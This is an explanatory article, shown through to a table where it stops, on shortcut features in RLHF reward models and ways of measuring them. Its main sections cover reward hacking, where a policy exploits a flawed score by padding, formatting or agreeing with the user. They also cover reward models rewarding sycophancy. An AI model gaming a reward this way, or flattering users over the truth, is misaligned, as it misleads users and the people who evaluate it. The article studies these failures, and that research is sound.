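# Shortcut features in reward models and comparison-free scoring in RLHF

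## What does a reward model do, and what is a shortcut in one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. They collect these judgments, fit a second model, called the reward model, to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever maps a situation to an action. Here, the policy maps a prompt to a response.

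A reward model only approximates the judgments it was trained on. It may give high scores to long or confident answers because answers like that won approval in its training data, and the policy will then drift towards such answers whether or not they are good. Researchers call a feature that is rewarded in this way a shortcut. Comparing two answers side by side may encourage shortcuts, since the showier answer stands out, and scoring each answer alone may avoid some of them. Testing this requires specifying where the comparison happens, because a training pipeline has three places for it.

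### From judgments to a trained policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. The first trains a pretrained model to answer questions by fine-tuning it on example questions and answers. Before this step, the model only continues text. For example, given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

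In the second step, developers sample two or more responses to each of a set of prompts and ask people or another AI model which response is better. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers then train a reward model on these labels. It is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Human judgment is expensive, and the datasets can be small. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained on 6,766 pairs of responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness model trained on 66,000. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *reWordBench* that small training sets leave reward models prone to overfitting on incidental features of style.

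In the third step the policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The policy also pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Written out, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

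Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response that the policy wrote, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, averaged over many prompts and responses. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes, the penalty is subtracted from each response's score, which becomes $r(x,y) - \beta(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$. If the policy is ten times as likely as the frozen copy to write a given response, that response loses about $2.3\beta$ points.

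The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. It is the same for a drift towards padded answers as for an equally large drift towards accurate ones. The reward model alone therefore determines the direction, and if it rewards padding, some of the policy's allowed movement will be towards padded answers. This is usually called reward hacking, meaning that the score rises while quality stays the same or falls.

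A reward model can also be used without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This selection also exploits a flawed score, because an overrated response would rank near the top of a large sample.

### Two losses

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. For preference labels the standard choice rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It sets the chance that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ to

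$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a chance of one half. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the underlying assumption that every response has a hidden value, that the judge perceives this value with random noise, and that the response with the higher perceived value wins. If the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, this assumption gives the formula above.

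Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the response that the judge chose and $y_r$ for the one that the judge rejected, the loss on one pair is

$$L_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives one response 2.0 and the other 0.5. The gap of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% chance that the judge prefers the first. The loss is 0.20 if the judge chose the first and 1.70 if the judge chose the second. In the second case, the next update pushes the two scores towards each other.

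The other standard loss needs ratings, that is, a score on a fixed scale for each response. If $s$ is the rating that response $y$ received, the regression loss is the squared error

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

Under a squared-error loss, predicting 3.2 for a response rated 4 gives a loss of 0.64, regardless of how any other response scores. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two responses' scores, so adding 100 points to both leaves it unchanged. This distinction affects which shortcuts a reward model can learn from each loss.

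Some losses fall between the two. Lambert describes one that Meta used for Llama 2. It subtracts a margin $m$ inside the sigmoid, so the chosen response has to outscore the rejected one by more when the judge strongly preferred it. The margin can be the difference between two ratings, so a 5 against a 2 gives $m = 3$. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it.

### Three places for a comparison

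The first place is the collection of labels, where a rater can either pick the better of two responses or give each a mark from 1 to 5. These methods can overlap. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, each rater received a prompt with two responses, rated each one separately on several scales, and then said which was better and by how much. The ratings were therefore absolute in form, but raters could see both responses when they gave them. The two kinds of label also carry different information. Among pairs whose responses had received the same helpfulness rating, the raters still agreed on a preference 45.5% of the time. Developers often convert one kind of label into the other. Lambert describes a common recipe, familiar from the UltraFeedback dataset, in which they pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one.

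Then there is the training loss, which either takes the difference between two scores or handles each response by itself.

The last place is the input of the finished scorer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) sorts reward models by this input. A pointwise model takes a prompt and one response and returns a number, while a pairwise model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the better one. An LLM judge, a general language model prompted to evaluate responses, can work either way. With the best-known judge prompt, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, the judge receives both responses in full and ends with a verdict of A, B or a tie.

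A standard Bradley-Terry reward model is trained on comparisons but does not make them when it scores. Its labels come from people comparing responses, and its loss compares pairs of scores, but after training it receives one prompt and one response and returns one number. The same model can therefore be called pairwise because of its loss or pointwise because of its input, and the literature uses the words both ways. *DeepSeek-R1* contrasts the "pairwise loss" of its helpfulness model with the pointwise training of its safety model, which learned from responses marked safe or unsafe. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call their model DeepSeek-GRM pointwise because it gives each response its own score from 1 to 10. But it can read several responses together before scoring them, and that is not comparison-free scoring, because each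 score could be influenced by the other responses.

| System | Labels | Training loss | Input when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry reward model | Choice between two responses | Compares two scores | One response |
| Bradley-Terry model on converted ratings | Rating of each response | Compares two scores | One response |
| Regression model of Wang and colleagues | Rating of each response, both in view | Squared error, no comparison | One response |
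| Safety model in *DeepSeek-R1* | Safe or unsafe, for each response | No comparison | One response |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Best of several responses, or a rating of a single one | Checks that the best response got the top mark | One response or several |
| LLM judge with the MT-Bench prompt | None | None | Two responses |

Many scorers take one response at a time, partly because this needs less computation than comparing pairs. A pointwise model needs $n$ evaluations to rank $n$ responses, whereas the number of pairs grows with the square of $n$ (*RewardAnything*, 2025). Sixteen responses to one prompt require 16 evaluations or form 120 pairs, and a training run repeats that work for every prompt in every batch.

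Whether comparisons cause shortcuts is therefore three questions, and an experiment on one does not settle the others. For example, a finding that LLM judges make mistakes when given two responses at once is about comparison in the input, so it implies nothing directly about a Bradley-Terry model, which scores each response separately.

### What counts as a shortcut

Suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mont Blanc. One response is "About 85 degrees Celsius, because air pressure is lower at that height." Another is "Water always boils at exactly 100 degrees Celsius. This is a basic physical constant, and it is the same everywhere on Earth, from the beach to the highest summit. You can be completely certain that your pan will reach 100 degrees there." The first response is correct, and the second is wrong even though it is longer and worded much more confidently.

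Suppose a toy reward model gives one point for a correct answer and 0.05 points for each word. The wrong response is 30 words longer, which earns it an extra 1.5 points, so it scores half a point higher than the correct one. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives it a 62% chance of being preferred. The model rewards correctness, but here the difference in length outweighs it. Confident wording would have the same effect if the model gave points for words like "always" and "completely certain".

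A shortcut is a feature of a response that predicts approval in the training data but does not itself make the response better. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on reducing reliance on shortcuts, lists length, formatting, verbosity, confidence markers and template-like phrases as typical cases. We can test whether a feature itself improves a response by imagining that only that feature changes and asking whether the response gets better. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides a response's contents into factors that determine its true reward and factors that do not, and requires the reward model's score to stay the same when only the latter change. For example, making a correct solution to a mathematics problem longer should not raise its score.

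The thought experiment has to include the prompt. One test item in Wu and colleagues asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. The better response is "Dolphin and shark." The worse one is a full sentence that names three, and its extra length is part of the problem. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has useful notation for such cases. It writes the attributes that matter as $C_i(Q,A)$, functions of the question and the answer together, and the spurious ones as $S_j(A)$, functions of the answer alone. "Names exactly two species" belongs to the first group because checking it requires the question. Raw word count belongs to the second, even when a prompt asks for 500 words, because the attribute that matters there is whether the answer keeps to the requested length.

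### Features that carry some information

Some shortcuts have nothing to do with quality. For example, raters might prefer responses that open by complimenting the question, even if such responses are right no more often than others. The compliment would then predict approval without carrying any information about quality. The way a dataset is assembled can also create such shortcuts by accident. Wu and colleagues found that in every mathematics item of RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models, the correct solution puts its final answer in a typeset box and the incorrect one puts it under a heading marked "Answer". The box therefore always identifies the correct solution within that set, but it is no evidence of correctness elsewhere.

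Length is a harder case because it is often partly informative about quality. A full answer to a four-part question takes more words than a bad one, so in many collections of responses the longer ones are better on average. Knowing a response's length therefore helps predict its quality, although adding words does not improve it.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how a reward model comes to depend on such a feature. A hidden variable, which the paper calls user engagement, affects both the quality of a response's content and its length. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measurement of content quality. The simulation sets the effect of length on preference to zero, but the fitted model still gives length a positive weight $w_L$, because length carries information about the part of quality that the noisy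 measurement misses. Padding a response by $\Delta L$ units without changing its content therefore raises its reward by $w_L \cdot \Delta L$. The simulation demonstrates this mechanism but does not show how large the weight is in real reward models.

A reward model can learn this shortcut even when the raters are careful. In the simulation, the weight on length helps the model predict which of two existing responses people preferred, because length and quality are correlated through a shared hidden cause. Optimisation breaks that correlation, since a policy in training can add words directly without improving quality. The same weight can therefore make a reward model more accurate on a fixed set of responses and still make it a worse target for the policy.

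## How can reliance on a shortcut be measured?

A shortcut can raise a reward model's accuracy, so researchers trying to detect one look at how the model's score depends on the feature rather than at its accuracy. The weakest measures show only that the feature and high scores occur together. Stronger ones involve changing the response or the prompt and measuring how much the score changes.

### Correlation

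The easiest measure to compute is the correlation between the reward and a feature such as word count. For a binary feature, such as whether a response contains a bulleted list, the equivalent is the average reward of responses with the feature minus the average reward of those without it.

Most collections contain many prompts with several responses to each, so the correlation between a feature and the score can be computed in two ways. Let $f_{ij}$ be the feature's value in response $j$ to prompt $i$, and let $r_{ij}$ be that response's score. The pooled correlation is between $f_{ij}$ and $r_{ij}$ over the whole collection. The within-prompt correlation is between $f_{ij}-\bar f_i$ and $r_{ij}-\bar r_i$, where $\bar f_i$ and $\bar r_i$ are the averages over the responses to prompt $i$.

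The correlation between length and reward can be positive across all responses pooled together but negative within each prompt. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of Peru, and its responses of 10 and 30 words score 2.0 and 1.5. Another asks for an essay, and its responses of 300 and 500 words score 4.0 and 3.0. The pooled correlation is 0.72 because the essays are longer and score higher than the short answers. Within each prompt, the longer response scores lower, and the correlation is −0.93 after subtracting each prompt's mean length and mean reward.

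Bradley-Terry training allows such differences between prompts. Its loss depends only on the gap between two responses' scores, so a reward model can add a different offset to each prompt's scores without changing the loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much these offsets matter. They scored 1,512 responses to 378 prompts with six reward models and kept the top 30% for each model. They then adjusted every score by subtracting the model's average score on separately generated responses to the same prompt. This adjustment doesn't change the ranking within each prompt, but it replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses.

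The selected responses also got worse, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a human helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. The offsets therefore carry information about which prompts received good responses. This information is useful for filtering a dataset, but it does not affect what the policy learns in RLHF, because an offset adds the same amount to the training objective whatever the policy writes. The within-prompt correlation is therefore a better predictor of what a policy will learn.

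The correlation between a reward model's scores and response length can mislead. If the longer answers to a prompt are also the better ones, a model that responds only to quality will still show a positive correlation. The usual Pearson correlation also captures only straight-line relationships, a weakness that *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out in some earlier methods for correcting reward models. A score that rises up to 300 words and then falls could have no correlation with length.

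### Regression on several features

Regression can separate features that tend to occur together. Put the features in a matrix $F$ with one row per response and one column per feature, for example word count, number of list items and a human quality rating. Put the scores in a vector $r$, and subtract each prompt's averages from both. Least squares then gives the coefficients

$$\hat w = (F^\top F)^{-1} F^\top r$$

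The coefficient $\hat w_k$ is the change in score that goes with one more unit of feature $k$ when the other features stay the same. If lists occur mainly in long responses and the reward model's score depends only on length, lists will correlate with the score, but their coefficient will be near zero once the regression includes length.

The adjustment covers only the features that someone thought to include. Suppose the true score depends on quality with weight $w_q$ and on length with weight $w_L$, and the regression contains length alone. The fitted coefficient on length is then, on average,

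$$w_L + w_q\, d$$

where $d$ is how much quality rises with each unit of length in the data. Take a reward model that ignores length ($w_L = 0$) and gives one point per unit of quality. If quality rises by 0.3 for every 100 words, the regression attributes 0.3 points to every 100 words.

Adding a human rating of quality reduces this error but probably does not remove it. Ratings are noisy, and length correlates with some of the quality they miss, so an audit can attribute to the reward model a weight on length that it does not have. It is also hard to separate the effects of features that almost always occur together. If nearly every long response is also formatted, the data provide little information about which feature matters, and the coefficients vary widely from one sample to the next.

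### Editing the response

An experimenter can measure reliance on a shortcut by changing that feature of a response while keeping its content the same, then scoring both versions with the reward model. One common statistic is the difference between the two scores. The other is the flip rate, the share of pairs whose ranking reverses when the experimenter adds the shortcut to the losing response.

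Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one in every pair of a test set, by 1.0 point on average. An experimenter pads each rejected response without adding information, which raises its score by 0.8 points. The average gap shrinks to 0.2. For a pair with the average gap, the Bradley-Terry formula now gives the chosen response a 55% chance of being preferred, down from 73%.

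The flip rate depends on how the gaps are spread around their average. If every gap is 1.0, no pair flips. But suppose ten pairs have gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.6, which also average 1.0. The padding flips the five pairs with gaps below 0.8, for a flip rate of 50%. A reward model can therefore look robust on a test set with large gaps and fragile on one with small gaps, even though padding changes its scores by the same amount on both.

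A low flip rate is also weak evidence that training will be safe, because a policy can pad its good answers as well as its bad ones. Under the penalised objective of RLHF, the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant for the prompt. With $\beta = 0.1$, if padding adds 0.8 points to an answer's score, training multiplies the probability of the padded version relative to the unpadded one by about 3,000, even if padding flips no pairs in the test set. The change in score is therefore more useful for training, but comparing it between reward models requires a scale, such as the average gap or the standard deviation of the scores.

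Simple edits, such as appending a fixed sentence, need only a template. To change tone or complexity, researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the response, but the model tends to change other things too. It may correct typos or tidy the formatting even when told to change nothing else. The difference in score then includes the effect of these extra changes.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, address this by rewriting twice. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ be a rewrite of response $y$ that has the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ one that lacks it. For a response that starts without the feature, a single rewrite gives the estimate $r(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - r(x,y)$, which compares a tidied text with an untidied one. The double-rewrite estimate is

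$$r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

Both texts have now passed through the rewriter, so the incidental changes it makes affect both scores and should cancel. For a response that starts with the feature, the estimate is $r(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - r(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$. Averaging these estimates over all the responses gives the estimated effect of the feature.

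To test the method, the researchers measured the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not change a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this single rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Rewriting the clean text to start with a vowel again left the score at −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is zero. As the researchers added more typos, the error of the single-rewrite estimate grew while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

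The choice of measure also changes conclusions about real reward models. For several high-ranking models, the plain difference in average scores gave a much larger estimate of length's effect than the double rewrite did. At least in the datasets Reber and colleagues used, much of the apparent length bias came from other differences between long and short responses.

The proof that the double rewrite is unbiased needs two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the feature's effect without interacting with it. Typos fit the first assumption well, since GPT-4o corrects them whichever direction it rewrites in. Length fits it less well, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens a response and remove them when it shortens one, so the difference in facts would not cancel. Whether a rewrite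 changed only what it should have is still a matter of judgment, and reading a sample of rewrites helps.

### Changing the prompt

Another way to audit a reward model is to keep the responses fixed and change the prompt. If response $y_1$ beats $y_2$ by the same margin for every prompt, the model is ranking the responses without using the prompt.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, ran this test on QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, using two of its training datasets. They replaced each pair's prompt with others from the same dataset, and the reward gaps stayed centred around their original values. This can happen under the Bradley-Terry loss because a given pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt. The model can widen the gap between them using features of the responses alone, and the loss falls just as it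 would if the model had used the prompt.

To put a number on this, they split the reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related remainder:

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

Averaging the reward over prompts is an unreliable way to find $r_2$ because a few extreme scores can dominate the average. In the paper's example, $y_1$ scores a million and $y_2$ scores 0 on one prompt in a thousand. On all the other prompts, $y_1$ scores 0 and $y_2$ scores 1. The averages are about 1,000 and 1, so $y_1$ looks far better, even though the model scores $y_2$ higher on 99.9% of prompts.

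Their alternative works with preferences. Let $\Delta r(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ be the gap under prompt $x$. The prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ is the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Once this constant is subtracted, the model favours neither response on average over prompts, with more weight given to prompts that could plausibly have produced the two responses. The left side falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so bisection can find the solution. In the example above, the solution is about −1, which correctly favours $y_2$.

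Mao and colleagues checked the measure on a dataset in which the chosen response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. During ordinary training, the prompt-free gap rose quickly for these pairs and fell for the rest, as expected if the model was learning to reward length. They also used the measure to guide training, updating first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and returning the others to the pool. When they trained on the length-biased data, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%. With 300,000 ordinary preference pairs and a larger base model, accuracy rose from 72% to 82%.

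A large prompt-free gap suggests a shortcut but does not prove one, because some merits, such as clear grammar or the absence of false statements, are largely independent of the question. Some shortcuts also depend on the prompt. For example, a preference for agreeing with the user can appear in the prompt-related part, because a scorer needs the prompt to identify the user's beliefs. The researchers also caution that the additive split may not suit every reward model, so they do not use $r_1$ itself as a score.

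Removing the prompt can give different results from swapping it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies both tests to reward models that score single mathematics solutions for correctness. Deleting the question changed the scores least. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions changed them more, and replacing the numbers in a question generally changed them most. In best-of-16 sampling from a 7-billion-parameter model, the solutions selected by a reward model had an average accuracy over four test sets of 66.5% when it was given the question and 66.1% when it was not. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy without any selection was 64.4%.

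Xu and colleagues conclude that these models score a solution more on its internal coherence than on its fit to the problem, but the evidence seems to support a narrower claim. A written solution usually repeats the numbers it starts from, so deleting the question removes little information, and the models' reaction to altered numbers shows that they use the question when one is present. An empty prompt is also unlike anything in most training sets, which makes the resulting scores hard to interpret. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescore each response under wrong prompts and a generic instruction. They also rescore it under three paraphrases of its own prompt, a useful control that shows how much rewording alone changes the scores.

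### RM-Bench

Benchmarks collect these tests into fixed sets so that researchers can compare many reward models. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies style and correctness separately. It provides a good and a bad response to each of roughly 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote both responses for most prompts, so a reward model cannot pick the good one just by detecting the stronger writer. In chat, the bad response contains deliberately inserted factual errors, and in code and mathematics it is a failed attempt at the same problem.

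GPT-4o then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every good version with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy is measured on the three comparisons where the good response has the more elaborate style, normal accuracy on the three where the styles match, and hard accuracy on the three where the bad response has the more elaborate style. Random guessing would score 50% on each.

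| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest overall average of nearly 40 models, but it did worse than guessing on hard comparisons, and in mathematics it got 28.4% of them right. On a test item about Schrödinger's cat, another reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

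Hard accuracy alone can be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. The researchers scored SOLAR, a chat model, by the probability it assigns to each response. It has the highest hard accuracy in the table but an easy accuracy of only 57.5%, which suggests a preference for the plainer response. A model unaffected by style would have about the same accuracy on all three measures, so the difference between easy and hard accuracy is a better sign of style bias than either number alone.

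The styles are not perfectly controlled either. In chat, the detailed plain-text responses average 351 tokens (words or pieces of words) when good and 406 when bad, so even comparisons with matching styles differ in length. The concise versions are summaries, so they may omit content as well as change the style.

RM-Bench is still used, for example in *AdaJudge* (2026), but little data links its scores to the performance of trained policies. *RM-Bench* compared four reward models with the policies trained against them and found a correlation of 0.55 between benchmark accuracy and performance on downstream tasks (p = 0.07). For RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21. Both benchmarks are audit sets, fixed collections of responses, so passing one does not guarantee that a correction will work on the responses a policy later writes.

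RM-Bench also treats style as irrelevant to quality, which is not always right. *RMGAP* (2026) tests cases where the prompt calls for a particular style. A language model receives four responses in different styles and writes a prompt to suit each one. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request for a teenagers' safety workshop. The newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 70.0 on RMGAP, and the Skywork model in the table above averages 64.7. A correction that made a reward model indifferent to style might improve its hard accuracy on RM-Bench but lower its RMGAP score.

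### reWordBench

reWordBench, by Wu and colleagues, starts from RewardBench and applies 28 transformations that should leave the better response better. Some use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks around the text. Others imitate ordinary noise through paraphrases or typing errors. The rest target code, mathematics or safety, for example by shortening the variable names in both programs.

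Most of the transformations apply equally to both responses. Adding quotation marks, for example, might make a response slightly worse, but it should not change which response is better. The benchmark therefore records the drop in ranking accuracy instead of the change in score. All seven of the tested reward models that output a score lost accuracy, as did all three of the tested language models that choose between two responses. Among the seven, the model that was most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

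A drop in accuracy does not always mean that a model relies on a shortcut. Typing errors, for example, may lower accuracy by making responses harder to read. The most informative transformations target a known pattern. In RewardBench's mathematics items, right and wrong solutions always use different answer formats. When the researchers swapped these formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so the model had evidently been using the format to identify the right solution.

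The same paper proposes a way to make reward models more stable. It trains on ratings and adds a penalty whenever a response and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ receive different scores:

$$L = \big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating, and $\alpha$, usually 10, sets the strength of the penalty. On RewardBench's difficult chat items, the transformations reduced an ordinary regression model's accuracy by 16.6 percentage points and the penalised model's by 8.7. When the paraphrases were added as extra training examples without the penalty, accuracy fell by 12.9 points. The improvement extended to transformations that did not appear in training.

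The penalised model's accuracy dropped less partly because it started lower, at 66.4% on the original difficult chat items against 70.6% for the unpenalised model. It was still more accurate on the transformed items, at 57.7% against 54.1%, but less accurate on both versions of the safety items. The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses and to choose training examples for a policy. An LLM judge preferred the outputs obtained with the penalised model in up to 59% of cases.

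## Which superficial features do reward models favour, and why?

Researchers have used these measures to find reward models that overrate long answers, technical vocabulary, vague claims, confident wording and agreement with the user. The preference for length has been documented the longest, and reward models' treatment of length has also changed the most since 2023.

### Length

Policies tend to write longer answers after RLHF, and early work mostly attributed this to the reinforcement learning algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced it to the reward model instead. They trained reward models and policies on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. Stack takes its labels from upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, with instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the one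 that would be labelled worse.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, within prompts | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
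| Win rate over the starting policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the fourth row, the researchers grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. A policy that learns to write better answers of the same length raises the averages within bands. On WebGPT, these increases accounted for only 2% of the gain in reward, and the rest came from responses moving into longer bands.

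The policies in the last row were trained with a formula instead of a reward model. The formula peaks at a target length, for example 156 tokens on WebGPT. Simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, rated these policies about as highly as those trained with a learned reward model. A learned reward model therefore had little advantage over a length formula on a standard evaluation of the time. The comparison cannot show that the policies were equally good, because the judges may themselves favour long answers.

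Newer reward models respond differently to length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from AllenAI, and an older, smaller one built on the language model DeBERTa. For grade-school mathematics problems, they generated wrong answers averaging 184 words, correct answers averaging 171, and padded versions of the correct answers averaging 477. A reward model unaffected by length would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. The DeBERTa model performed at chance with the unpadded answers but usually picked the correct one once it was padded. Several of the newer models did worse with the padded answers, sometimes ranking a shorter wrong answer above the correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated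 to remove the preference for length.

Giving a 477-word solution to a school problem a lower score is reasonable, since most readers would probably prefer a shorter one, but letting brevity outweigh correctness is a mistake. On more ordinary responses, length now seems to matter less than it did. Across 64 responses per prompt, the within-prompt correlation between reward and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value over the five models. Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, though with different prompts and policies.

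Researchers disagree about how much of the length effect is an error. Singhal and colleagues concede that length may be legitimate to optimise because longer answers can be more informative. One of their results supports this. Taking the longest of eight responses from the starting WebGPT policy gave an average length of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the policy trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The trained policy therefore learned something besides length, and the researchers suggest that the penalty for diverging from the starting policy discouraged repetition and encouraged more descriptive answers. Fein and colleagues cite an analysis by Hu and colleagues (2025), which explains length bias by a response's desirability and information density rather than by a mere spurious correlation.

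The best evidence on the other side comes from the Stack dataset. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length, then trained a new reward model and policy. The new policy averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and the judges preferred it to the ordinary RLHF policy 57% of the time, even though any preference they had for long answers would have counted against it. On RLCD, the policy trained this way won only 44% of the time. So how much of the length effect is legitimate probably varies between datasets, and a correction that removes all of it will sometimes remove useful information.

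### Lists, jargon and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared how reward models and human readers judge edited responses. They used the double rewrite to make pairs that differ mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference dataset.

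For each feature, the skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model scores the version with more of that feature higher, and the miscalibration rate is the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. Across all features, the models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs.

Lists had a high skew rate of 89.5%, but people chose the lists about as often, and the miscalibration rate was only around 15%. The test questions were single sentences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and a list may be a good format for answering many of them. A high skew rate alone therefore doesn't show that a feature is a shortcut.

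Jargon and vagueness are clearer cases. The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of these pairs, which is worse than chance. In one vagueness pair, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one mentions weight, body composition, health and well-being without explaining any of them. Most of the vagueness questions came from research on language processing, where readers need specifics, so the result may not apply to casual questions.

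### Agreement with the user

The four reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but they still disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of individual pairs. This is possible because a model and a group of readers can each pick the flattering answer half the time but on different questions. LLM judges chose the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

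Fein and colleagues tested reward models' agreement with users on questions with known answers. They kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. Ideally, the rate of agreement with the suggestion would be 0% when it is wrong and 100% when it is right.

| Reward model | Agrees with wrong suggestion | Agrees with right suggestion |
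|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

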